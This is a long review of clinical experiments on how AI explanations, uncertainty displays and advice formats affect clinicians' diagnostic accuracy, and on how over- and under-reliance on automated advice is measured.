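Before 2023, regulators had called for explanations to limit the damage from model errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested whether explanations do this. The trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023, so its models are old, but it remains one of the largest experiments on the question.

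The researchers randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. Six had predictions, three from a normal model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. In the AI cases, 231 participants saw only the predictions, and 226 also saw heat maps.

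In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biases, in which the model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The heat maps for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so a clinician could in principle have seen that something was wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
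|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 68.3% to 77.8% |
| Normal AI | 2.9 points above baseline | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Normal AI with heat map | 4.4 points above baseline | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased AI | 11.3 points below baseline | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Biased AI with heat map | 9.1 points below baseline | 4.9 to 13.2 |

When clinicians used the biased model, their accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heat maps than without them (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left them about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

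The most likely reason is that the clinicians did not know how to interpret a highlighted bone. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heat map shows a location, and the clinician must work out that the location is medically irrelevant, that the model has probably learned a shortcut, and that the prediction is therefore worth ignoring.

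The participants worked from written cases, and the team designed the biased models to fail, so the 11-point drop is not an estimate of the harm from an ordinary device. The trial also tested only image-based explanations.

### Image explanations since then

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of at least 30 clinicians published up to May 2025. Thirteen studies measured how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. This count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, but it suggests that explanations are not a dependable safeguard.

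In several experiments, most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction rather than from an explanation of it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

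Nicolson and colleagues tested a more sophisticated explanation, which matched parts of an ultrasound image with parts of earlier scans, much as a sonographer might compare a foetus with a 30-week one she has seen before. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with the explanation as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation, but again the second improvement was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

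The averages hid large differences between participants. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some participants got worse. Age, clinical experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict who would benefit. The study provides little evidence about the size of the effect because it had only ten participants, who all did the stages in the same order. But it suggests that a manufacturer who tests an explanation on a few friendly doctors may learn little about how other doctors will respond.

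Explanations that clinicians can check against the original image seem more promising. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 experiment on fluid around the lungs, used such explanations with chest X-rays. But every participant saw the same advice, correct or incorrect, with a given X-ray, so the effects of the advice are hard to separate from the difficulty of the image. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, found that one format let radiologists verify individual lesions but not the logic used to determine the stage from them.

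### Explanations from language models

The most favourable recent result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from images and a short text. One group had no AI, one saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

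Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with using no AI. The diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures give only limited support to that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning still followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the bare diagnosis followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. So the reasoning did not clearly help radiologists reject errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), which gave that group better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead after a statistical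 adjustment for this difference, but the researchers found no significant effect from it in the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong.

The result for the ranked list is more worrying. Radiologists followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses, so a list looks like the cautious design. The researchers suggest that a list of five options falsely seems complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

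Citations can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that retrieves passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

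The citations helped indicate whether the system's answer was correct. The system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating an answer judged that at least one source supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if one did.

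These numbers are small, and nobody randomised the quality of the citations. Physicians who were already inclined towards the wrong answer may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not fully explain the errors. Still, the gap between 92% and 35% is large. A genuine passage about a similar disease may also mislead.

### Confidence scores and uncertainty displays

A device could instead show the model's level of certainty. This seems the more direct remedy, but researchers have studied it much less. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested it. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty.

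In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of dispensed pills with reference images. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI. For the checks with AI, half of the pharmacists saw only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from the model, which had a tall green peak when the predictions agreed and a flat spread of colours when they didn't.

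The researchers report that the histogram protected against the most dangerous error, in which the AI approves the wrong drug. Pharmacists with the histogram rejected the drug 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% without it. But each pharmacist faced this situation only twice, so each group made only 30 of these decisions, of which 25 were correct with the histogram and 23 without it.

The evidence on false alarms is better, with 240 decisions per group. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct drug, pharmacists overruled it 86.2% of the time with the histogram and 81.2% without. Pharmacists who had no AI accepted the correct drug 94.6% of the time. Over all decisions, however, the AI group without the histogram was correct slightly more often (94.2% against 93.1%), mainly because the histogram group rejected more correct drugs that the AI had approved. This may be acceptable, since an unnecessary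 second look does less harm than a patient taking the wrong pill.

The same team recorded where the pharmacists looked. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the uncertainty display made pharmacists look at the pill images for longer, but Lester and colleagues report that it shortened reaction times in most situations. These results are hard to reconcile and leave it unclear whether the display made pharmacists more careful.

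*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a 2026 experiment in which nine physicians reviewed outlines that AI had drawn on spinal scans. An uncertainty display raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut the average review from 45 seconds to 39. The display may have directed their attention efficiently, or they may equally have checked less because the device looked more trustworthy, and trust scores cannot show which.

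Another technique, conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer chooses a rate, such as 90%, and the method builds sets that contain the true answer at least that often on average, provided that new patients resemble those used to set it up. A set with two answers shows the doctor that the data are inconclusive. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found in 2026 that the sets reliably included the right category but often added unlikely ones. Given how radiologists responded to GPT-4's lists, a manufacturer should test such sets with clinicians before assuming the sets encourage caution.

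### Opaque models and interpretable models

Some researchers conclude that manufacturers should worry less about explaining their models and more about testing them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked because they could see that it helped patients. On this view, an opaque model that has performed well in several hospitals is safer than a transparent one that nobody has tested properly. A Swedish randomised trial of screening mammography offers some support. According to Sánchez, it compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading in about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with no sign of more cancers appearing between screening rounds. This is good evidence of benefit, whether or not the radiologists could follow the model's reasoning.

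Defenders of interpretable models reply that a trial's average result may not apply to a particular patient. The patient may have a metal implant that was rare in the trial, or the hospital may have changed its scanner. The sepsis model with the AUC of 0.63 was already in use when outsiders found how poorly it performed. If doctors can follow a model's calculation, they may notice that it omits something they know about the patient.

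Supporters of validation can cite the Jabbour trial in response, where the explanation pointed to an irrelevant feature but clinicians mostly failed to use that information. They would rather have the hospital monitor results, which can reveal error patterns that no individual doctor would see.

Jabbour and colleagues tested a heat map added to an opaque model, so their result may not apply to models that are simple to begin with. The Centor score for strep throat, for example, is a short list of signs that a doctor can add up by hand, so the explanation is the calculation itself. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a telehealth experiment in which clinicians trusted this familiar score slightly more than two AI displays. The AI's recommendations were always correct, however, so the experiment could not show whether clinicians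 would have caught an error.

The case for interpretable models seems strongest where a few measurements predict the outcome nearly as well as a complex model does. It is much weaker for images, because nobody has a short list of rules for reading a CT scan. The IMDRF working group accepts that explainability may reduce performance somewhat, and suggests that less explainable models may need more clinical evaluation to earn clinicians' trust. The extra evaluation is sensible, though the reason for it should be patient safety at least as much as trust. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study in acute care, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but a persuasive explanation that misrepresents how the AI produced its output would presumably increase it too.

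### What a display must show

To judge one output, a clinician needs to know how likely it is to be wrong for this patient and what to check. Together, the arithmetic and the experiments suggest that the display should show:

- The score or probability, and whether it is close to the threshold.
- How often this result is right among similar patients in this clinic.
- What the device cannot detect, and which information about the patient it did not use.
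- A warning if the patient or the image differs from those in the manufacturer's tests.
- Evidence that the clinician can compare with the original, such as a marked spot on the scan or the exact passage in the notes.

For the device in the worked example, the screen might read "Flagged. In this clinic, about 8 of every 100 flagged patients have the finding." This is much more useful than "positive, 90% accurate", even though it sounds less impressive.

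The labelling appendix of the IMDRF draft lists measured performance, performance in subgroups, known limitations and how to interpret the output, and the working group wants users to have such information at the most appropriate time and place. The appendix does not list predictive value, so a manual can contain everything listed in it and still leave the doctor unable to judge the result on the screen.

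None of these experiments tested all five items together, and Tsai and colleagues warn that extra information can add to the user's mental load. In an emergency there may be room for only one sentence, and the best choice is probably to state the chance that the result is wrong.

The predictive value is also the hardest figure for a manufacturer to supply, because it depends on how common the finding is in a particular clinic. The manufacturer's own tests provide the sensitivity and specificity, but somebody at the hospital has to count the cases, and count again when the mix of patients changes.

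## Why clinicians rely too much or too little on AI, and how to measure it

Even with a well-designed display, the clinician has to decide whether to follow the device's advice. Psychologists studied this decision in pilots and plant operators long before hospitals bought AI. They described two mistakes: following wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejecting correct advice (under-reliance).

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

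Airlines automated their cockpits largely to reduce human error, but automation introduced new errors. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also gives an example of people relying too little on automation, from paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits.

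In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on the people who must work with it, and thought this could promote both misuse and disuse.

The term "automation bias" comes from the same period. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and used the term for errors that people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People treat the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves.

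*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows the effect. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or a map position needed a response. Across 100 such events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

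Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The students' joystick task was very different from treating patients, but their instruments were never wrong, so following the aid when it contradicted a gauge was clearly a mistake. Doctors have no instrument that is always right. If the software is right more often than the doctor on a certain kind of scan, deferring to it may be sensible, yet IMDRF's broad definition of automation bias seems to cover this too. A fair measure therefore has to count clinicians' responses to wrong advice separately from their responses to right advice.

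### Complacency, anchoring and loss of skill

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working well. It explains missed events better than it explains wrong actions, because a person can look at contradicting evidence and still follow the machine. Skitka also rejects the idea that the students were simply inattentive, because the group without the aid caught nearly all of the same events.

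Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion one encounters, whatever its source. A radiologist who hears from a colleague that a tumour is "about three centimetres" may measure it as close to three. The usual measures of reliance don't separate anchoring from automation bias. To find out how much of an effect is due to automation, a researcher would have to give clinicians identical advice, telling some that it came from a computer and others that it came from a colleague.

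Automation bias also differs from skill loss. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe automation bias as an acute failure of judgement at the bedside, whereas changes in skill develop over a long period of use. Automation bias can therefore lead even a highly skilled doctor to follow a wrong AI result on the first day of use.

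### How omission and commission errors arise

An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. In the emergency department with the CT software, it might happen like this:

1. The software marks suspicious scans, and the doctor gets used to studying the marked ones closely.
2. A scan with a small bleed scores just below the threshold, so it has no mark.
3. The doctor takes the missing mark as reassurance and looks only briefly.
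4. The patient goes home with the bleed.

A commission error is acting on wrong advice:

1. The software marks a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed.
2. The doctor sees the mark before forming an opinion.
3. The doctor either doesn't examine the spot properly, or does so, thinks it looks like calcium, and decides that the software must have detected something more.
4. The doctor stops the patient's blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke.

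Skitka distinguishes two possibilities in the third step. People may act without seeking other information, or they may notice it but discount it in favour of the machine's output. The difference matters for design because making the original scan easier to open would help a doctor who hadn't looked at it, but would do little for one who had looked and disbelieved it.

Omission and commission errors are harder to tell apart when a device reports negative results. A doctor who accepts an incorrect "no bleeding found" misses a bleed, as in an omission error, but also follows an explicit wrong statement, as in a commission error. Two research teams testing the same device could report different commission rates because they classified this case differently.

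The absence of an alert can be evidence that a diagnosis is absent, but clinicians risk giving it more weight than the device's miss rate justifies. In the earlier worked example, 891 of the device's 892 negative results were correct, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore that. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that clinicians must not treat the absence of an alert as such evidence, which is probably too strict.

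### Why people over-rely

Checking an AI's output takes time and attention, and people weigh that effort against what they could gain. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake might send an unprofessional email to their boss than when they were judging the sentiment of a tweet. The high stakes in medicine should therefore encourage checking, but most head scans are clear, so the expected benefit of checking any single one can seem small even though a missed bleed is disastrous.

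Workload makes the problem worse, because a busy doctor has less attention to spare. Automation did not appear to free up attention in Skitka's experiment. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it, and they were no better at tracking the target.

Past reliability also affects how well people monitor automation, according to Parasuraman and Riley. A doctor who checks every output from software that is right 39 times out of 40 will usually find that the check was unnecessary. But people can also rely too much on an automated aid even when they underestimate its accuracy. Students in Skitka's study estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. Telling doctors that a device makes mistakes may therefore change their beliefs without changing their behaviour much.

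Lee and See treat self-confidence as separate from trust in its influence on reliance. A junior doctor who doubts her own reading may follow software that she doesn't particularly trust. Raees and Papangelis similarly report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI advice, especially when the task is complex. An accurate idea of when one is likely to be wrong helps more than greater confidence alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) compares the number of answers participants thought they had got right with the actual number, and argues that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance.

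Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warn that professionals who see AI outputs as authoritative or infallible may stop questioning them. They also describe "operator's dropout", in which operators come to rely too much on AI because they do not have to stay actively involved in the analysis. These warnings are expert opinion and do not include an estimate of how common the problem is.

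The effects of responsibility and blame are harder to study. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task, but they reported this after the flights, and some may have been excusing their mistakes. Fear of blame gives doctors another reason to comply. If a doctor overrides a warning and the patient deteriorates, the hospital record shows the override, while following the same device into an error may look more like ordinary practice. But fear of blame could also make the doctor who signs the report refuse to rely on a result that she can't defend.

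Older research gives some support to the IMDRF working group's concern about devices that seem to reason like people. Lee and See review evidence that people respond socially to computers. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. Neither phrase indicates how accurate the advice is. This social response may well be stronger with current language models.

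Greengrass suggests that clinicians who hand over tasks like ranking diagnoses to such a system may also stop judging for themselves whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the output fits the patient. Greengrass calls this "metacognitive offloading". The paper proposes ways to test this theory but does not test it.

### Why people under-rely

*A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), considered both under-use and over-reliance, but later researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and eight reported a measure of under-reliance.

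Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They say this often happens because the designer did not consider how rare the condition is when choosing between false alarms and misses. Only about 8% of the flags from the earlier device with 90% sensitivity and specificity were correct, so a doctor who dismissed them all would be right 92% of the time. The doctor would also miss nine of the ten patients who had the finding. (Alert fatigue is a separate cause of ignored warnings.)

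Seeing AI make a mistake also causes clinicians to rely on it too little. Psychologists call this "algorithm aversion". It seems particularly likely with medical software because the software's errors can look absurd to a person. If it misses one large bleed that any student would spot, a doctor may stop trusting it to find small bleeds, even though it detects those better than she does.

Lee and See describe trust as having high "specificity" when it matches the abilities of each part or function of a system. A doctor who has seen the software mistake a metal clip for a bleed should discount its results for patients with clips, but has little reason to discount the rest. If her trust has low specificity, that mistake lowers her trust in everything the software does.

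A clinician can also trust a device and still not use it. Lee and See mention operators who had no time to engage the automation, or for whom the effort outweighed the benefit. If doctors are ignoring a hospital's software, the hospital should perhaps check how many clicks it takes to open a result before training them to trust AI.

The harm from under-reliance is easy to overlook because the patient gets the same care she would have received before the hospital bought the device. But when the manufacturer argued that the device's benefits outweigh its risks, it presumably assumed that doctors would act on correct results.

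### Measuring reliance from changed answers

Clinicians' own reports of how much they rely on a device are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for observing what clinicians do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

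A better method has the clinician answer alone, shows the advice, and then lets the clinician revise the answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for cases where one of the two was right at first and the other wrong:

| Clinician at first | AI advice | Clinician keeps own answer | Clinician switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
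| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Two rates follow:

Over-reliance = right answers changed to wrong after bad advice ÷ cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong

Under-reliance = wrong answers kept despite good advice ÷ cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right

Researchers often report the complements of these rates. "Relative self-reliance" is 1 minus over-reliance, and "relative AI reliance" is 1 minus under-reliance.

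Suppose a clinician judges whether each of 200 scans shows a bleed. The AI is wrong on 40 of them. Before seeing the AI's advice, the clinician is right on 30 of those 40 and on 120 of the other 160. After seeing it, the clinician changes 9 right answers to wrong and 24 wrong answers to right.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Clinician right at first | 120 | 30 | 150 |
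| Clinician wrong at first | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right changed to wrong | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong changed to right | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Clinician right at the end | 144 | 21 | 165 |

Over-reliance is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. Under-reliance is 16 ÷ 40, or 40%, because the clinician kept 16 of the 40 wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. The clinician's accuracy still rises from 75% to 82.5%, above the AI's 80%.

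Two other common measures are less informative because they don't account for whether the AI was right. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, here 163 of 200, or 81.5%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician adopted the AI's answer, here 33 of 70, or 47%. A manufacturer could report a rise in either without showing that anything had improved.

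### Why average accuracy hides automation bias

The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two kinds of switch:

Change in accuracy = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) ÷ all cases

In the example this is (24 − 9) ÷ 200, or 7.5 percentage points. Any two counts that differ by 15 give the same result. A very sceptical clinician who corrected 15 answers and spoiled none would finish at 82.5%, with no over-reliance and 62.5% under-reliance. A very compliant one who corrected all 40 and spoiled 25 would also finish at 82.5%, but with 83% over-reliance. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference, although the second clinician would be far more dangerous if the AI got worse.

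Even the original clinician's gain depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose the hospital changes its scanner and the AI is now wrong on 80 of the 200 scans. If the clinician is still right 75% of the time alone, and responds to good and bad advice at the same rates as before, 18 wrong answers become right and 18 right answers become wrong, so the clinician no longer gains any accuracy from using the AI.

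Skitka's experiment shows the same pattern with real data. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, so the aid helped overall. But on the 12 events where the aid failed, students who had it were right about 5.6 times, compared with about 11.8 times for the others.

A combined score for "appropriate reliance" can also hide the problem, because it mixes cases where the advice was correct with cases where it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

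The spoiled answers matter most for a risk file. In each case, the clinician would have diagnosed the patient correctly without the device, and the patients who benefited from it are different people. An error may also harm one group more than the other. If the 9 spoiled answers were missed bleeds and the 24 corrected ones were false alarms, the department might have been safer without the software.

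### Weight of advice and signal detection

Counting switches works for yes/no answers. For estimates on a continuous scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

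If a sonographer first estimates that a foetus is 210 days old, the model estimates 200, and she settles on 204, the weight is (204 − 210) ÷ (200 − 210), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate. The formula also doesn't include the true age, so a weight of 0.6 means that her estimate became more accurate if the foetus is 200 days old, but less accurate if it is 212.

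Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a clinician might accept wrong advice. She may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or she may be too willing to switch in general. For the initial disagreements, let H be the share of good advice that she accepts and F the share of bad advice that she accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Her sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells good advice from bad, and is unrelated to a test's sensitivity to disease. If d′ is 0, she accepts good and bad advice equally often. Her criterion, c, is positive if she leans towards keeping her own answer and negative if she leans towards switching.

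In the 200-scan example, H is 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6, and F is 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3. These values give a d′ of about 0.78 and a c of about 0.14, so the clinician has some ability to recognise bad advice and slightly prefers her own answer.

Now suppose she becomes more willing to switch but no better at judging advice, and accepts half of the bad advice. With the same d′, she would accept about 78% of the good advice. She would change 15 right answers to wrong ones and correct about 31 wrong ones, so her accuracy would rise slightly, to about 83%, even though over-reliance rose from 30% to 50%. A training course that only made clinicians more suspicious would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Reporting d′ and c together would show whether a course had improved clinicians' judgement or only made them more reluctant to switch.

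These formulas assume that the clinician's judgements follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, and they need a reasonable number of disagreements. With only two or three wrong outputs per clinician, the estimate of F is nearly useless.

### Why studies that show the advice first cannot measure switching

Many devices display their result as soon as the clinician opens the scan, and some experiments copy this. The researcher then has no record of what the clinician would have answered alone. In the example, the clinician ends up wrong on 19 of the 40 scans where the AI is wrong. The advice changed her answer from right to wrong on 9 of these, and she would have been wrong on the other 10 without it. If she had seen the advice first, the researcher would have recorded 19 errors but couldn't have told which ones the advice caused.

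Such studies often call the whole 19 ÷ 40, or 47.5%, "over-reliance". By the same method, under-reliance is 16 ÷ 160, or 10%. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use both approaches, so the same clinician could have an under-reliance rate of 10% in one paper and 40% in another. Comparing devices therefore requires checking the denominators first.

A comparison group without AI partly solves the problem. If similar clinicians without AI are wrong on 10 of the 40 scans and clinicians with AI are wrong on 19, the bad advice has raised the error rate by 22.5 percentage points. This is good evidence of harm, but it is a net figure, so it does not show how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

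Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's makes them examine the scan properly, which over-reliant clinicians might not do at work. The test therefore probably underestimates over-reliance in departments where the AI's result appears immediately. It is particularly unsuitable for measuring omission errors, where clinicians miss a finding because the AI didn't flag it, since they have already searched the whole scan before seeing the AI's result. Some clinicians may also defend their first answer simply because they have committed to it, which would exaggerate under-reliance.

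It also reveals nothing about cases where the clinician and the AI agree from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out. In the 10 cases where both were wrong, the AI's advice changed no answers, but it may have reassured a doubtful clinician who would otherwise have asked a colleague.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used the answer-first method at least in part, and 20 studied novices, many of whom had no expertise in the task. The formulas apply equally well to doctors, but the typical rates from these experiments may not.

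## What experiments with clinicians found about automation bias

In most experiments where clinicians saw wrong advice from a computer, some of them followed it and made errors. The reported effects range from 5% of all decisions to a 60-point difference in accuracy, partly because the researchers measured different things. In other experiments, clinicians made little use of good advice.

### Early studies of prescribing

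*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research from several fields on how often people over-rely on automated advice, focusing on healthcare. In the medical studies that recorded how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) points out that those studies did not report how often the software was wrong. The range is hard to interpret without that figure, because even clinicians who accepted almost any advice would rarely make this mistake if the software were nearly always right.

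Goddard's thesis also contains an experiment with 26 British general practitioners (GPs). Each GP wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, saw advice from a simulated decision support system, and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong 30% of the time.

Before the advice, the GPs were right in 262 of the 520 decisions (50.4%), and afterwards in 303 (58.3%). They corrected 68 wrong prescriptions and changed 27 right ones to wrong ones. Goddard reports the latter as a rate of 5.2% of all decisions. This rate is low partly because 364 of the 520 decisions came with right advice, which gave the GPs no reason to abandon a right answer.

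Goddard also gives the 27 as 17.3% of the 156 pieces of wrong advice. This figure is more useful but still understates over-reliance, because the GP was probably already wrong in about half of those cases. Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, so the GPs should have received it after about 79 of their 262 right answers. They changed 27 of them to wrong ones, or about 34%. By the same reasoning, they received good advice after about 181 wrong answers and corrected 68 of them, or 38%. They seem to have accepted bad advice almost as readily as good advice.

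Goddard's test is consistent with this estimate. Of the 95 changes between right and wrong answers, 72% were from wrong to right, about what one would expect if GPs switched regardless of the advice's quality and the advice was right 70% of the time. Goddard concludes that people may be unable to tell good advice from bad when they see only the advice.

The study's main weakness is its sample, because the GPs who took part may have been unusually interested in such software. A mailing company emailed 3,005 GPs, of whom 119 opened the message and 23 visited the study's website. The other participants came through personal contacts. Distrusting the simulator did not always prevent errors. Of the four GPs who said afterwards that they had found it unreliable, two had changed a right prescription to a wrong one.

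### Mammograms with wrong ratings and missing marks

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger effect. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

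| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The standard deviations were 4 to 14 points, so these gaps are much larger than the usual differences between readers in the same group.

The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the 60-point gap between inexperienced readers' accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions does not show how much the wrong ones lowered their accuracy. The correct suggestions presumably raised it. If these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and the correct ones raised it by about 20.

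Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues compared how readers interpreted mammograms with and without AI in a pilot study that *Radiology* published in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked where they looked. Forty of the cases had cancer, and the AI failed to mark it in 14.

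For those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with AI (p = 0.002). The misses were omission errors. With AI, the readers looked slightly less carefully, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47 and holding each for an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes seem far too small to explain why detection nearly halved. Many readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, which would fit the "looking-but-not-seeing" effect that *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes.

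Readers did better with AI even on normal cases where it had falsely marked something. They were right 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something as suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did so with AI, although the AI had marked three areas. It scored those areas 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, so the readers may have taken a low score as evidence that the area was harmless.

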